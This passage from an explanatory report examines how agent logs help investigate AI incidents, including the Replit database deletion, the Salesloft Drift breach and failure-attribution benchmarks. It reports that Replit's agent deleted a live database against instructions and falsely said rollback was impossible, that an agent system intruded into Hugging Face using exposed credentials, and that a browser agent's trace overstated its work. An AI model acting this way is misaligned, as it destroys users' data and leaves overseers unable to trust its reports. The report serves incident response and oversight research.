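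| Payment | Ask the bank to stop or return it | Money the recipient has already moved |
| Email to an outsider | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of the contents |

A log gives the company information about a sent message but no control over it. Once the auditor's mail server has accepted report.csv, the file is on someone else's computer. Email recall generally works only within one organisation's mail system. A thief won't delete the file, but an auditor with a duty of confidentiality will probably do so and confirm it in writing.

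The log can help staff reverse changes made inside the company. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details and the log keeps both the old and new values, staff can restore the old ones. An entry that records only "supplier updated" would force them to search backups or call the supplier.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

An agent's account of an incident is a poor guide to what staff can recover. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database behind his application, even though he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit couldn't roll back databases.

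In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin first repeated the agent's claim, then reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so accounts differ on how he recovered the data. Either way, the agent was wrong, and a user who trusted it could have given up on data that was still there.

A better test would have been to list the versions in the backup system and restore one to a separate copy. Restoring to a copy would also have protected the current data if the backup was incomplete.

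A rollback can also destroy evidence. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers later edits, database changes and the "AI conversation context". A company should therefore save the conversation that led to the deletion before rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is probably the most important of these changes, since an agent working on the development copy can't damage the live one. According to NDTV, Masad also said that Replit had backups and could restore them with one click.

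Watching a log would often be too slow to prevent this kind of loss. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that another coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds.

### Salesloft Drift

The 2025 Salesloft Drift breach is a good example of logs helping victims after a theft. Drift is an AI chat product for sales and marketing. Attackers had access to the development platform of its owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In August they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* reports more than 700 affected organisations.

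The attackers used Drift's credentials directly and didn't need to trick the chat agent, so even a perfect record of its conversations would have been little help. The useful evidence was in Salesforce, which held the data.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers deleted their query jobs but the logs survived. Victims could check when Drift's connection had signed in and which queries it had run. They could also ask Salesforce for the attackers' exact queries and use them to work out which records and fields the attackers had requested. One query was for the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 20 active users, and another was for up to 10,000 support cases.

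Cloudflare, one of the victims, reconstructed the attackers' activity from 11:51 on 9 August until 17 August. It then analysed the support cases to decide which customers to warn. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), those cases contained 104 programming keys that Cloudflare had to deal with. Investigators needed the data as well as the list of queries, because the queries alone would not have revealed the keys.

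Cloudflare learned of the breach from others on 23 August, six days after the last activity in its timeline. Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, at least 12 days after the theft began. The logs were very useful for reconstructing the theft, but Cloudflare did not discover it from them in time.

Salesloft also assessed the breach too narrowly at first, indicating that it affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A company that had checked only its Salesforce logs could have missed the email access. No victim's logs could show what the attackers did with the data afterwards, so Larsen and colleagues advised replacing every exposed credential.

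### Notifying those affected

In the invoice case, the company would need to consider notifying the 46 suppliers and possibly a data protection regulator. EU law generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The organisation can notify before its investigation is complete and send further details later.

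*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that a full description of an agent in an incident report includes the model's name, the agent's permissions and memory, its tools and their versions, the data it could reach and its connections to other agents. A company that has to assemble all this after a leak may easily use up the 72 hours. Suppliers need to know much less, mainly which of their details went to whom and what the company has done about the leak.

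Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a July 2026 intrusion before it had finished investigating. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It had used AI for much of the detection and analysis.

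On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). It later attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model. It also identified other organisations whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used, which would have been hard to discover from one victim's logs. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline that OpenAI had contributed to. Investigators may therefore need records from both the victim and whoever ran the agent.

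In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach praises the caution of the first notice. Even if investigators see no bulk copying in the logs they reviewed, data may have left by a route those logs didn't cover. The invoice company should likewise tell suppliers which systems and dates it has checked, instead of promising that no other data leaked.

### How well people read traces

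A complete trace is useful only if someone can find the error in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

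For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant steps. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, and half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
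| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seemed to help people catch errors about 15% faster, but they caught no more of them. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer. The study was small, and the speed difference could be chance. The statistical evidence for the rise in false confidence is only slightly stronger, because it comes from 22 judgements, a count derived from the published averages.

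The check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement appeared as met even if that reasoning was wrong. A similar display for the invoice run might show a green tick next to "summary totals only". An investigator should open the attachment before trusting the tick.

Running more checks doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one result that would have exposed the hidden defect. Investigators therefore benefit from asking early which record would prove their current explanation wrong. If staff think only one run leaked data, that record is the list of all runs that read the vendor's note.

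### Models that look for the faulty step

A company with thousands of traces to check may want a model to find the errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 184 failed runs involving several agents. The model had to name the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

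Working out from a log which agent caused a failure, and at which step, is difficult even for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs, or roughly 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The models of the time identified the correct agent in 53.5% of cases at best, and the exact step in 14.2%.

Newer methods do much better. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1% of runs from a hand-built one. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and named the right agent in 72.3%. Its method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows an error back to its source. Its answer was within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of runs, which would often be close enough to give an investigator a starting point. The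 paper didn't test the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do better.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 126 of the same failed runs. Depending on the method, the first choice was correct in 4.8% to 45.2% of runs, while random guessing would have been correct in 11.9%.

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators planted an error in each run. Deng and colleagues found the exact step containing the error in 80.3% of the 300 text runs they used. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs on the grounds that performance on them is nearly saturated.

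These scores may overstate how well models diagnose real failures. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step's reasoning on its own. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one system, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored nearly 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

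The results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to real incidents. The best methods find the exact step in about half of these failures. But even these failures were mostly wrong answers to research questions, with no attacker or leak involved.

A single faulty step also explains only part of a leak. In the invoice run, that step would be copying the raw rows, but the company still needs to know why the finance manager approved the email and why no rule checked the attachment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes across the whole system of people, software and rules.

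### Whether logs reduce losses

No published study seems to have measured whether agent logs help real companies detect incidents sooner or reduce their losses. *Agents of Chaos* lists time to detection and remediation among the things researchers still need to measure.

The closest evidence is from CatchBench, which also tested whether software could recognise a failing run before it finished. It scored each method by the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method scored 0.818 on coding tasks but only 0.645 on simulated customer service, which is much closer to ordinary business work. The customer service result is a weak warning signal, and the test didn't measure whether acting on it would have prevented any harm.

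A company could run its own test by planting a fake leak and timing how long two teams take to investigate it, one with the full agent log and one with only the mail server's log. The difference would show how much time the agent log saves. The effect on losses would depend on the incident. In the invoice case, even immediate detection would have been too late to keep the file from the auditor, but staff could have removed the second copy from the shared folder before anyone opened it.
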